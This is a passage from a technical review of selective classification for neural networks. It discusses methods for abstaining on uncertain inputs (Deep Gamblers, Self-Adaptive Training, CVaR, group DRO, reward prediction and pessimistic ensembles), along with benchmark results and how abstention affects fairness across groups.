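| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Deep Gamblers did better partly because its network was more accurate to begin with. At full coverage its error rate was 10% lower than the standard network's. At 80% coverage it was 37% lower, so its ranking was probably better too, but at 70% the gap was gone. Few errors are left at that point. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the lowest and highest rates in the last row correspond to about 22 and 30 wrong answers.

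The comparison is cleaner on SVHN, where full-coverage error rates were almost equal. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.61% with softmax response, 0.53% with SelectiveNet and 0.51% with Deep Gamblers. The error bars for Deep Gamblers came from networks with neighbouring values of o, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

### Does the gambler's loss improve the representation?

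Liu and colleagues hypothesize that their results come from the network's internal representation, the numbers its last hidden layer computes for each input. They plotted this layer in two dimensions for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classes formed well-separated clusters with the gambler's loss, while six of the clusters from a standard network were hard to separate. Such plots can distort distances.

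Another experiment tested the loss on unfamiliar inputs. A small network learned to separate two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The test data included a third cloud, centred at (5, −5), that was absent from training. A standard network, using a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities (higher when they are more evenly spread), rejected the third cloud only after most of the other points. The network trained with the gambler's loss rejected it about as readily as points near the boundary between the two training clouds.

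This is weak evidence because the third cloud is centered at (5, −5), exactly on the ideal boundary between the training clouds, x + y = 0. A network that had learned only to abstain near the boundary, and extended the boundary in a straight line, would reject the third cloud without detecting that it was unfamiliar. A cloud at (5, 5), far to one side of the boundary, would have been a harder test. The training data contain no points in either place, so the loss alone does not determine the reserve there.

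In 2024, *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* trained the hidden layer so that inputs from the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. Adding techniques from Self-Adaptive Training improved its results further, which suggests that a better representation and a loss for abstaining can complement each other.

### Self-Adaptive Training

In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and found that a standard network eventually memorised the wrong labels. Earlier in training, however, its predictions matched the original labels about 80% of the time, whereas only 60% of the training labels did. The network's predictions could therefore help to correct the labels.

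Their method works as follows:

1. Each training example starts with its given label as the target, so the target has probability 1 for that label and 0 for all others.
2. The targets stay fixed for the first 60 epochs, by default.
3. After that, the method updates each target t once per epoch, replacing it with 0.9t + 0.1p, where p is the network's current prediction.

For selective classification, the network also has an abstention output. Let t_y be the target's current probability for the given label, p_y the network's output for that label and p_a its output for abstaining. The loss is

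−t_y · log p_y − (1 − t_y) · log p_a

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), a longer version of the paper, explains that t_y balances the two terms. If t_y is close to 1, the loss is almost ordinary cross-entropy. If it is small, the network learns to abstain on the example.

Suppose a training image has the label "cat", but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of only 0.2. The target t_y falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates and to 0.30 after twenty. For a fixed target, the loss is lowest when the abstention output p_a equals 1 − t_y, so the best p_a for this image rises from 0 to 0.52 and then to 0.70. The gambler's loss has the same payoff for every example throughout training, whereas this loss increasingly favours abstention on examples whose labels the network fails to predict, which are likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled. An unfamiliar kind of input is missing from the training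 set, so it never gets a target.

In 2020, Huang and colleagues reported relative improvements of up to 50% over the best earlier methods on two datasets.

### Abstention output or softmax response

In 2023, Feng and co-authors proposed ranking inputs by the ordinary class outputs of a network trained with one of these losses. Pugnana and colleagues describe the method as training a network with the SelectiveNet or Self-Adaptive Training loss, then ignoring the abstention output and thresholding the softmax response. Feng and co-authors reported that this beat the learned abstention scores at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. They also added a loss term that penalises high entropy, which favours decisive predictions.

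If they are right, a loss for abstaining is useful mainly because of its effect on the classifier. That would fit the calculation for Deep Gamblers, in which the reserve at best repeats the information in p. The reserve does worse on the smudged digit, where its ideal value is zero although the largest class output is only 0.6, so softmax response would reflect an ambiguity that the reserve does not.

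*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that softmax response is sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits instead. Two losses may produce logits of different scales, so a comparison of their softmax responses may partly reflect that difference.

In 2025, Rabanser and Papernot proposed a way to test whether a classifier's confidence score omits information about its errors. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, using softmax response, temperature scaling, Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles of five networks. For each method, they then trained a small second network to predict the classifier's loss from its last hidden layer. If the second network predicts errors better than the softmax response does, the hidden layer contains information about errors that the score doesn't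 reflect. If it does no better, Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the ranking is effectively optimal. That is a strong conclusion, since the small network may fail to find the information, or the hidden layer may not contain it.

### The 2024 benchmark

Pugnana and colleagues tested these losses far more widely than the original papers had. They compared 18 methods, including Deep Gamblers, four versions each of SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training, and ensembles of ten networks, on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. On each dataset, all methods used the same type of network, and they tuned the settings of each loss separately. They used 60% of the data for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They tested seven target coverages from 70% to 99%.

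Easy and hard datasets can be compared by dividing each method's error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, with both rates measured on the inputs the method answered. A ratio of 0 means the method made no errors, and 1 means it did no better than that classifier. The table shows the average ratios for several methods.

| Method | Datasets | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
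|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, one network | two classes | 0.488 | 0.363 |
| Softmax response, ensemble | two classes | 0.485 | 0.365 |
| Deep Gamblers | two classes | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| Softmax response, one network | more than two | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Softmax response, ensemble | more than two | 0.182 | 0.117 |

Deep Gamblers was the worst of all 18 methods on two-class datasets. It started with more errors, and abstaining removed fewer of them. Moving from 99% to 70% coverage reduced its relative error by 8%, compared with 26% for softmax response.

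The ensemble with softmax response always had the best average rank, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied at the top, depending on the coverage and the type of task. Self-Adaptive Training was never significantly worse than the leaders, whether it used its abstention output or softmax response. SelectiveNet was significantly worse at least once when it used its own selection head. It was never significantly worse when it used softmax response instead, unless it was also trained with the entropy term. These results partly support Feng and co-authors, and they give little reason to expect SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers to outperform an ordinary network. The comparison used one type of network per dataset and a single data split, and it did not include text.

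Pugnana and colleagues also gave the networks images of random pixels, on which the ideal coverage is zero. No method rejected all of these images on every dataset. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, most methods classified nearly all of them. Ensembles did best when their score was the entropy of the combined outputs, classifying 22% of the random images on average. They classified 35% with softmax response, the score that ranked ordinary test images best.

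A system with low average error can also abstain disproportionately often on the rarer class. On seven two-class datasets in which that class made up at most a quarter of the data, Pugnana and colleagues measured how common it was among answered inputs. At 70% coverage, its share with SelectiveNet was only 0.375 times its share in the full data. With Deep Gamblers the figure was 0.413, and 11 of the 18 methods were below 0.5. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. At SelectiveNet's ratio, the system would answer 700 cases, including only about 26 of the ill patients, and leave the other 74 to doctors. That may suit a hospital, but Pugnana and colleagues warn that reviewers could come to treat an abstention as a sign of a bad case. Only two methods kept the ratio close to 1, and both set their thresholds to protect the ranking of the rarer class against the common one.

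## Training on the worst losses or the worst group

Training a network to minimise average loss can leave it performing badly on a small part of the data. One remedy is to minimise CVaR, the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. Another is to divide the data into groups and train on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both are usually called risk-averse or robust objectives, and one would naturally expect them to make a classifier more selective about which cases it answers.

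### CVaR as a training loss

For n training examples, the simplest way to compute CVaR is to sort the losses and average the αn largest. Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. The ordinary average is 0.6. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest, 1.75.

A second formula, the dual form, avoids sorting. For a cut-off η, compute

η + ( max(0, ℓ₁ − η) + … + max(0, ℓₙ − η) ) / (αn)

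CVaR is the smallest value of this expression over all η. In the example, η = 0.8 gives 0.8 + (0.7 + 1.2)/2 = 1.75, while η = 0.5 gives 1.9 and η = 2.0 gives 2.0. Training can adjust η by gradient descent along with the network's weights.

Simeone proves that CVaR is also the highest average loss under any reweighting of the data that makes no example more than 1/α times as common as before. In the example, the limit is five times, so the worst reweighting puts half the weight on each of the two largest losses. Minimising CVaR is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst data distribution in a stated set. Here the set includes only changes in how common the training examples are, so minimising CVaR gives no direct protection against a photograph of an eleventh animal species, which the training data don't contain.

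*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation where this objective makes sense, in which a minority makes up a share α of the population but nobody recorded who belongs to it. The minority's average loss cannot exceed CVaR at level α, because CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the population. This bound can be very loose. For example, a classifier with a 5% error rate has a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1, even if the minority's error rate is also only 5%.

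### Noisy gradients and Ada-CVaR

Deep networks train on small random batches, which work poorly with the cut-off formula. An example with a loss below η contributes no gradient, and one above it contributes 1/α times its usual gradient. At α = 0.01, a batch of 100 contains on average one example with a loss above η, whose gradient is multiplied by 100, and about 37% of batches contain none. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, had to use much smaller learning rates to avoid numerical overflow, which slowed training.

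Their own method, Ada-CVaR, draws high-loss examples more often and leaves the size of their gradients alone:

1. A sampler starts by giving every training example the same probability.
2. It draws an example or a small batch, and the network takes an ordinary gradient step.
3. The sampler raises the weight of each drawn example, by more if its loss was high or its probability low.
4. It turns the weights into new probabilities, none of which may exceed 1/(αn).

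Training begins with the ordinary average and gradually concentrates on the worst losses. In one comparison, Ada-CVaR needed 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, while ordinary training needed 9. A smoothed version of the cut-off formula needed 21, and the plain version never exceeded 70%.

On CIFAR-10, the plain version's CVaR was nevertheless at least as low as Ada-CVaR's. The plain version had learned to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, which keeps the worst losses down but makes the predictions nearly useless. With cross-entropy, an even spread over ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3 on every image, whereas a confident mistake that leaves the true class with a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

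Ada-CVaR matched the accuracy of ordinary training on three image datasets. Curi and colleagues also trained it on versions of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and tested it on the unchanged test set. Ada-CVaR clearly beat ordinary training with the VGG16 network, but the two methods performed similarly with ResNet-18. A likely reason is that a large enough network fits every training example, which makes both the average loss and CVaR zero and leaves no high-loss examples to train on.

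### Why CVaR adds nothing when only errors count

Cross-entropy is a proxy used in training, and most users care about errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that for a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, the CVaR of the error count provides no information beyond the error rate.

The proof is short. Let e be the error rate, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each right answer. If e is at most α, the worst share α contains all the errors, and the average loss within it is e/α. If e is larger than α, the worst share consists entirely of errors and its average loss is 1. So

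CVaR = min(1, e/α)

This never falls as e rises, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. The ten inputs from the first section fit the formula, with an error rate of 0.3 and a CVaR of 0.6 at α = 0.5. When the error rate exceeds α, CVaR is less informative than the error rate. At α = 0.1, for example, classifiers with error rates of 0.3 and 0.6 both have a CVaR of 1.

The theorem compares classifiers on a single fixed dataset. Training on the CVaR of the cross-entropy loss may still produce a different network, and sometimes one that does better on shifted data, as Ada-CVaR did with VGG16. But when the loss counts errors on the fixed dataset, that network cannot have a lower CVaR than the most accurate deterministic classifier.

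The result does not apply to randomised classifiers. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every input, picking one at random for each input gives at most a 0.2 chance of error on any input. Average accuracy is still 90%, but the 10% CVaR, computed from these error probabilities, is 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the five alone. More generally, Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

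The example makes randomisation look better than it is, because a majority vote of the same five classifiers would be right on every input. With randomisation, the error rate on a given day is still about one in ten, but the risk is spread so that no input is certain to get a wrong answer. That may matter to a person whom a deterministic system would misjudge every time. Zhai and colleagues point out that randomising also creates a loophole, because someone refused a credit card can keep applying until they are approved.

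They trained 50 or 100 networks in sequence, giving more weight each time to examples that earlier networks had got wrong, and then chose how often to use each network. On four datasets this gave a lower CVaR than a single network at small α, but it reduced accuracy on the majority of examples. Training even 30 networks this way took three to six times as long as training one network normally. Mislabelled examples are also a problem, because they tend to have high losses and so get extra weight. Self-Adaptive Training does the opposite with such examples, moving their targets towards abstention.

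### Adding an abstain option

The proof depends on there being only two possible losses. Abstaining adds a third, and CVaR and the average can then disagree.

Suppose system A answers everything and errs on 2% of inputs, with a loss of 1 per error. System B never errs, but it abstains on 10% of inputs, with a loss of 0.3 per abstention. A is better under an average-loss objective, with an average of 0.02 compared with 0.03 for B. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of A's cases include all of its errors, so its CVaR is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The worst 5% of B's cases are all abstentions, so its CVaR is 0.3, which is lower than A's. When α is above about 0.067, A has the lower CVaR.

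A tail objective can therefore favour caution only if the model has a cautious option, such as abstaining. Without one, the objective only rewards making fewer errors. The near-uniform outputs on CIFAR-10 fit this account, since cross-entropy lets a network be cautious by spreading its probability across classes. The network did this on almost every input, which gives a selective classifier little basis for ranking them.

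A network that abstains does not always have the lower CVaR. If A erred on only 1% of inputs, its CVaR at α = 0.05 would be 0.2, and it would beat B on both CVaR and average loss. At A's original error rate, average loss could also select B without CVaR, if each error had a loss above 1.5. The calculation compares two trained networks, so it doesn't show that gradient descent on CVaR would find one like B, which has to identify the tenth of its inputs on which to abstain.

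### Training on the worst group

If the training data come with group labels, a more direct method is group DRO, which chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

max over groups g of the average loss of θ on group g

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) presents this as DRO with a particular set of distributions. If the set contains every mixture of the groups, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

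The negative result for CVaR does not apply to training on the worst group. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data, and two classifiers both have an error rate of 10%. One errs equally often in both groups, while the other errs on 5% of the majority and 55% of the minority. Their zero-one losses have the same CVaR at every α, but their worst-group error rates, which are computed using group labels, are 10% and 55%.

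Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, compared training on the worst losses with training on the worst group, treating each class as a group. They trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with small perturbations designed to cause errors. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 51.4% and a worst-class accuracy of 23.5%. Sampling difficult classes more often raised worst-class accuracy to 32.0% but lowered the average to 50.1%. Sampling difficult individual images more often raised worst-class accuracy only to 23.7%.

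### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

None of these results involve abstention. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five datasets that abstaining when unsure did not help the badly served group most, even though the system makes most of its errors there. In each dataset, the label usually occurs with an irrelevant attribute that networks learn to rely on. They made one group for each combination of label and attribute, trained ordinary networks without group labels, and used softmax response as the confidence score.

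| Dataset | Task | Irrelevant attribute | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | support device in the X-ray | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | mixed |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rises slowly |

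Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the worst group is usually blond men, more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

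Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on the X-ray dataset can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

### The distribution of margins

Jones and colleagues explain these curves with a quantity they call the margin. It equals the confidence score if the prediction is right and minus the confidence score if it is wrong. (They rescale softmax response so that a score of zero means complete uncertainty, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) With a threshold τ, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is −τ or below, and abstains in between. Accuracy among answered inputs is therefore

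P(margin ≥ τ) / ( P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) )

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention raises accuracy most for the best group and lowers it for the worst. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions including the normal, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy that starts above 50% and worsens accuracy that starts below. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group starts below 50%. It doesn't explain Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst group starts above 50% but has a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues leave such curves, which neither steadily rise nor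 steadily fall, as an open question.

A group can also gain from abstention but get less than its share of the improvement. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but draws them at random, regardless of group. On all five datasets, the real system did worse than the reference on the worst group. For example, if the data consist of the first two groups in the table and the second makes up a tenth of them, the reference has an accuracy of 84% on the second group at τ = 1, while the real system has 68%.

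They prove that the shortfall occurs at every threshold when the two groups' margin distributions come from a certain family, which includes the normal, and differ only by a shift. This is roughly true for the X-rays. A system can match the reference only if the worst group's errors are close to a margin of zero, where abstention removes them first, but in practice many of those errors were confident.

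### How far group DRO repairs it

Since large gaps at full coverage make the problem worse, Jones and colleagues retrained the networks with group DRO, which made those gaps much smaller. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the group-blind reference, though it still fell slightly short on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The margin distributions of the worst group and the whole population also became much more alike, although group DRO does not directly optimize for this.

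A few curves were still irregular. Accuracy fell for two MultiNLI groups at around 20% overall coverage, where the system was answering less than 1% of each group. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and judged 17 of the labels to be wrong, so the drop may be due more to labeling errors than to the network.

The main obstacle to using group DRO is its need for group labels. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it requires them for all training and validation examples. The paper adds that a low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee good accuracy on new examples from that group. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise. Group DRO also protects only the groups specified for it. *Towards Provably Fair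 Machine Learning* (2026) criticises work on fair abstention for usually checking only coarse groups, which can hide differences between smaller subgroups.

### Later evidence on groups

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that abstention can treat groups unequally, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the unequal treatment to under-represented groups having the highest uncertainty. In an income-prediction task, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that when a classifier abstained on uncertain cases, false-negative rates still differed by up to 0.4, the gap between white men and Black women. The paper's method also abstains when a check for discrimination flags a prediction. When the researchers let it reject more cases for this reason, error rates became nearly equal.

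*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a milder case in models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19–22% of cases for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. Abstention rose with age, from 15–18% for the younger year groups to 22–29% for the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. These are only abstention rates, so they do not rule out accuracy gaps like those Jones and colleagues measured.

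The choice of confidence score matters too. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They kept the models and their predictions fixed and compared two scores. One was the gap between the two largest logits, which ranks images exactly as softmax response does on the two-class Waterbirds task. The other was the largest logit alone.

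With thresholds set for 80% coverage on Waterbirds, selecting images by the gap score gave the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less coverage than the population as a whole. Using the largest logit instead reduced this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate among answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds changed the gap score, so some of the apparent confidence about the bird came from the background.

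The advantage did not carry over to NICO++, a set of 60 object categories photographed in six kinds of context. The largest logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models it did not make coverage any more equal, and adding random noise to the gap score did at least as well on both coverage and error. Sahoo and colleagues use noise as a baseline because enough of it always evens out coverage by making the ranking meaningless. A method that evens out coverage is therefore of little use if noise can do the same with a smaller increase in error.

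Another option is to give each group its own threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions grouped by topic and difficulty. With a single threshold set to keep the error rate below a limit, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials once the mix of groups changed. Separate thresholds eliminated these violations for two of three models on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a second benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on every question.

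## How a network can come to abstain on unfamiliar inputs

Learned abstention outputs, CVaR and group DRO all act on training examples. They do not determine what a network outputs for an input unlike anything in its training data, which depends on how the network extrapolates. Two mechanisms can lead to abstention on such inputs. In one, a single network's outputs drift towards a fixed default, and the designer arranges for that default to favour abstaining. In the other, many networks trained on the same data disagree about the input, and the system acts on the most pessimistic prediction.

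### Drift towards a default output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks whose inputs have many dimensions, such as images and text. Their hypothesis is that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs move towards one constant value. That value is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all. For a loss ℓ and training labels y₁ to yₙ, the best such prediction is the constant c that minimises

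( ℓ(c, y₁) + … + ℓ(c, yₙ) ) / n

Kang and colleagues call a network's default output on unfamiliar inputs the optimal constant solution. It depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the default is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10% for each. With squared error, it is the average target. Some networks predict a number together with a variance, and their default variance is that of all the training labels, which is usually much larger than the variance they predict for a familiar input. This growth in predicted variance counts against a simpler account in which all outputs shrink towards zero.

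Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two sets perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs were to the default. This held for all three losses, and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The test on reviews was somewhat biased toward this result, because it included only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on misclassified inputs.

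### Why the outputs drift

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, and that part contributes little to Wφ. The product is therefore smaller than for a training input, and the same thing happens in the next layer.

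Suppose each of five layers preserves 95% of the length of familiar features but only 60% of the length of unfamiliar ones. After five layers, 77% of the familiar signal remains, but only 8% of the unfamiliar signal. For an unfamiliar input, the output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

Kang and colleagues measured each of these steps on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, Wφ became shorter as the shift grew, and less of φ lay along the main directions of W. When they set Wφ to zero at a late layer, the network's output was close to the default. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in small networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network.

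Kang and colleagues' theory covers a simpler case, deep two-class networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent pushes each weight matrix in such networks towards responding to a single direction. Kang and colleagues prove that the output is small if the features of unfamiliar inputs have only a small component along that direction in at least one layer. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, and their measurements support the hypothesis. They also prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, over the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the default only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

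### Predicting the reward of each action

Kang and colleagues used this drift to make a network abstain by training it to predict rewards. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, the same rewards that gave a confidence threshold of 0.8 earlier. For ten classes, the network has eleven outputs, one for each class and one for abstaining. Each output predicts the reward for its action, and training minimizes the squared error of these predictions. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

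If the classes are equally common, choosing a given class is right for one training image in ten, so its default is

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so the network abstains when its predicted reward for every class is negative. This can happen well before its outputs have drifted all the way to the default. Suppose the network predicts a reward of +1 for the top class on a familiar image, and its outputs then move a fraction λ of the way to the default of −3.5. The predicted reward for that class becomes 1 − 4.5λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.22.

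The default can favor answering over abstaining. For a class that makes up a share q of the training data, the default is 5q − 4, which is positive when q is above 0.8. In a screening dataset where 99% of exams are healthy, the default for "healthy" is 0.95, so drift would lead the system to classify an unfamiliar scan as healthy. It would abstain only if the penalty for a missed cancer were more than 99 times the reward for a correct answer. At full drift, the system makes the same decision as Chow's rule applied using only the class frequencies.

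### What the experiment compared

Kang and colleagues tested the reward predictor on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a collection of home and office objects. They compared it with a standard classifier that always outputs its most likely class, and with an "oracle" version of that classifier. For the oracle, they applied temperature scaling using the shifted test data, which no real system would have, and then set the best possible threshold on the softmax response.

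The standard classifier, the reward predictor and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the distribution shift grew, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, and the reward predictor's lead over the standard classifier widened. The reward predictor earned less than the oracle, but that gap was small compared with its lead over the standard classifier.

The standard classifier could not abstain, so the result does not show that reward prediction beats a confidence threshold. A standard classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would also abstain under drift, because its default is 10% for each class. The two approaches are closely related, since an accurate reward predictor applies Chow's rule in different units. Any advantage would have to come from how the network learns, for instance from using squared error instead of cross-entropy. Kang and colleagues wrote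 that their method was probably no better than the best existing ones. They argued that drift makes a system cautious only if its default favours a cautious action.

### When outputs move away from the default

One of the two reported failures involved adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to make a network err. On adversarially altered digits, the outputs were further from the default than on ordinary digits, and the feature vectors were longer in every layer.

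The other was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards the default when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The network gave noisier faces higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

In both cases the feature vectors grew longer, so the condition for drift was not met. An image can be very unlike the training data and still strongly activate a feature the network has learned. The same may be true of the random-pixel images that many networks classified in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues.

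An older result seems to contradict the hypothesis. Hein and co-authors proved in 2019 that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exactness at Inference*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The outermost regions extend forever. Along a ray that stays inside one of them, the logits change at a constant rate, so the gap between them usually keeps growing. For example, if the logits of a two-class network start equal and one gains 0.5 on the other per unit of distance, the softmax response is 0.62 after one unit and 0.993 after ten.

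The two results involve different kinds of distance. Hein and co-authors move along a ray indefinitely, eventually reaching pixel values that no camera would record. Kang and colleagues tested ordinary and corrupted images, and their theory limits the length of the input vector. Both effects can occur in the same network. If the final bias is removed from the simplified networks in Kang and colleagues' theory, multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies the output by ten, so even a weak signal from an unfamiliar image becomes strong if the image is bright enough.

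Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that predict an unbounded number from few inputs and have no normalisation layers. One of their examples is a network fitted to x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network fitted this way continues roughly in a straight line beyond 3 and predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. They expect outputs to converge to a constant when the input has many dimensions, the outputs pass through a softmax, or the network normalises its features.

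This explanation is only partly satisfactory for selective classifiers. A softmax output cannot exceed 1, but it can still approach 1 for a wrong class, which is the failure that matters here. The reward predictor has no softmax, so its prediction for a class has no upper limit. Kang and colleagues also saw the features shrink in networks without normalisation layers. Rocha and colleagues did not repeat Kang and colleagues' experiments.

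### Acting on the most pessimistic networks

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, also trained networks to predict the reward of each action, but they trained 2,000 of them. The networks had different initial weights and saw the training examples in different orders. A procedure called k-of-N then turned them into a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability for each image:

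1. Draw N networks at random from the ensemble.
2. Compute the average reward that the current policy would earn according to each network.
3. Keep the k networks with the lowest figures.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that do better on average under those k networks.
5. Repeat with a new draw.

With k = N, the policy maximises average predicted reward. With k = 1 and a large N, it is optimised for something close to the worst case. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the objective approaches CVaR at level k/N. CVaR here is computed over the worst share of networks, whereas CVaR as a training loss is computed over the worst share of training examples. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best policy for its objective, provided that rewards are the only uncertain effects of each action.

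Suppose three networks are given a photograph of a boot and estimate the reward for answering "3" as 0.9, 0.7 and 0. All three estimate 0.25 for asking for help. The average estimate for "3" is 0.53, so a 3-of-3 policy answers. The two lowest estimates average 0.35, so a 2-of-3 policy answers too. If the third network estimates no more than 0.25 for any digit, a 1-of-3 policy asks for help.

### The digit task

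Those rewards come from the main experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues. The networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, naming it wrongly earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. The test images included handwritten letters and photographs of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training. The table shows how often each policy asked for help.

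| Test images | One network | 1-of-20, all images optimised together | 1-of-20, each image optimised alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |
| Digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |

Accuracy on digits stayed between 96% and 99% for every policy. When the most cautious policy gave an answer for a letter instead of asking for help, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as o, s or z.

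Optimising each image alone made a large difference because of how step 3 selects networks. Suppose network P estimates a reward of 0.9 for answering on a boot and 0 for answering on a shirt, while network Q estimates the reverse. For either image alone, the lowest estimate for answering is 0, so a 1-of-2 policy asks for help. When the policy is optimised on both images together, answering both earns an average of 0.45 under either network's estimates, which is more than the 0.25 for asking for help, so the policy answers both. CVaR over a whole population can favour answering for the same reason. To get the cautious figures, a system would have to run the optimisation again for every new image.

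The comparison with a single network has much the same weakness as the experiment by Kang and colleagues. With a payoff of 0.25 for asking for help, a single network answers whenever its best estimate exceeds 0.25, which is a very low threshold. Raising the threshold until the network also asked for help on 2% of digits would make it ask for help on more of the clothing. Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not test this, so the gap between 2% and 89% may come partly from a stricter threshold and only partly from better detection of unfamiliar images.

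### Why the networks must disagree

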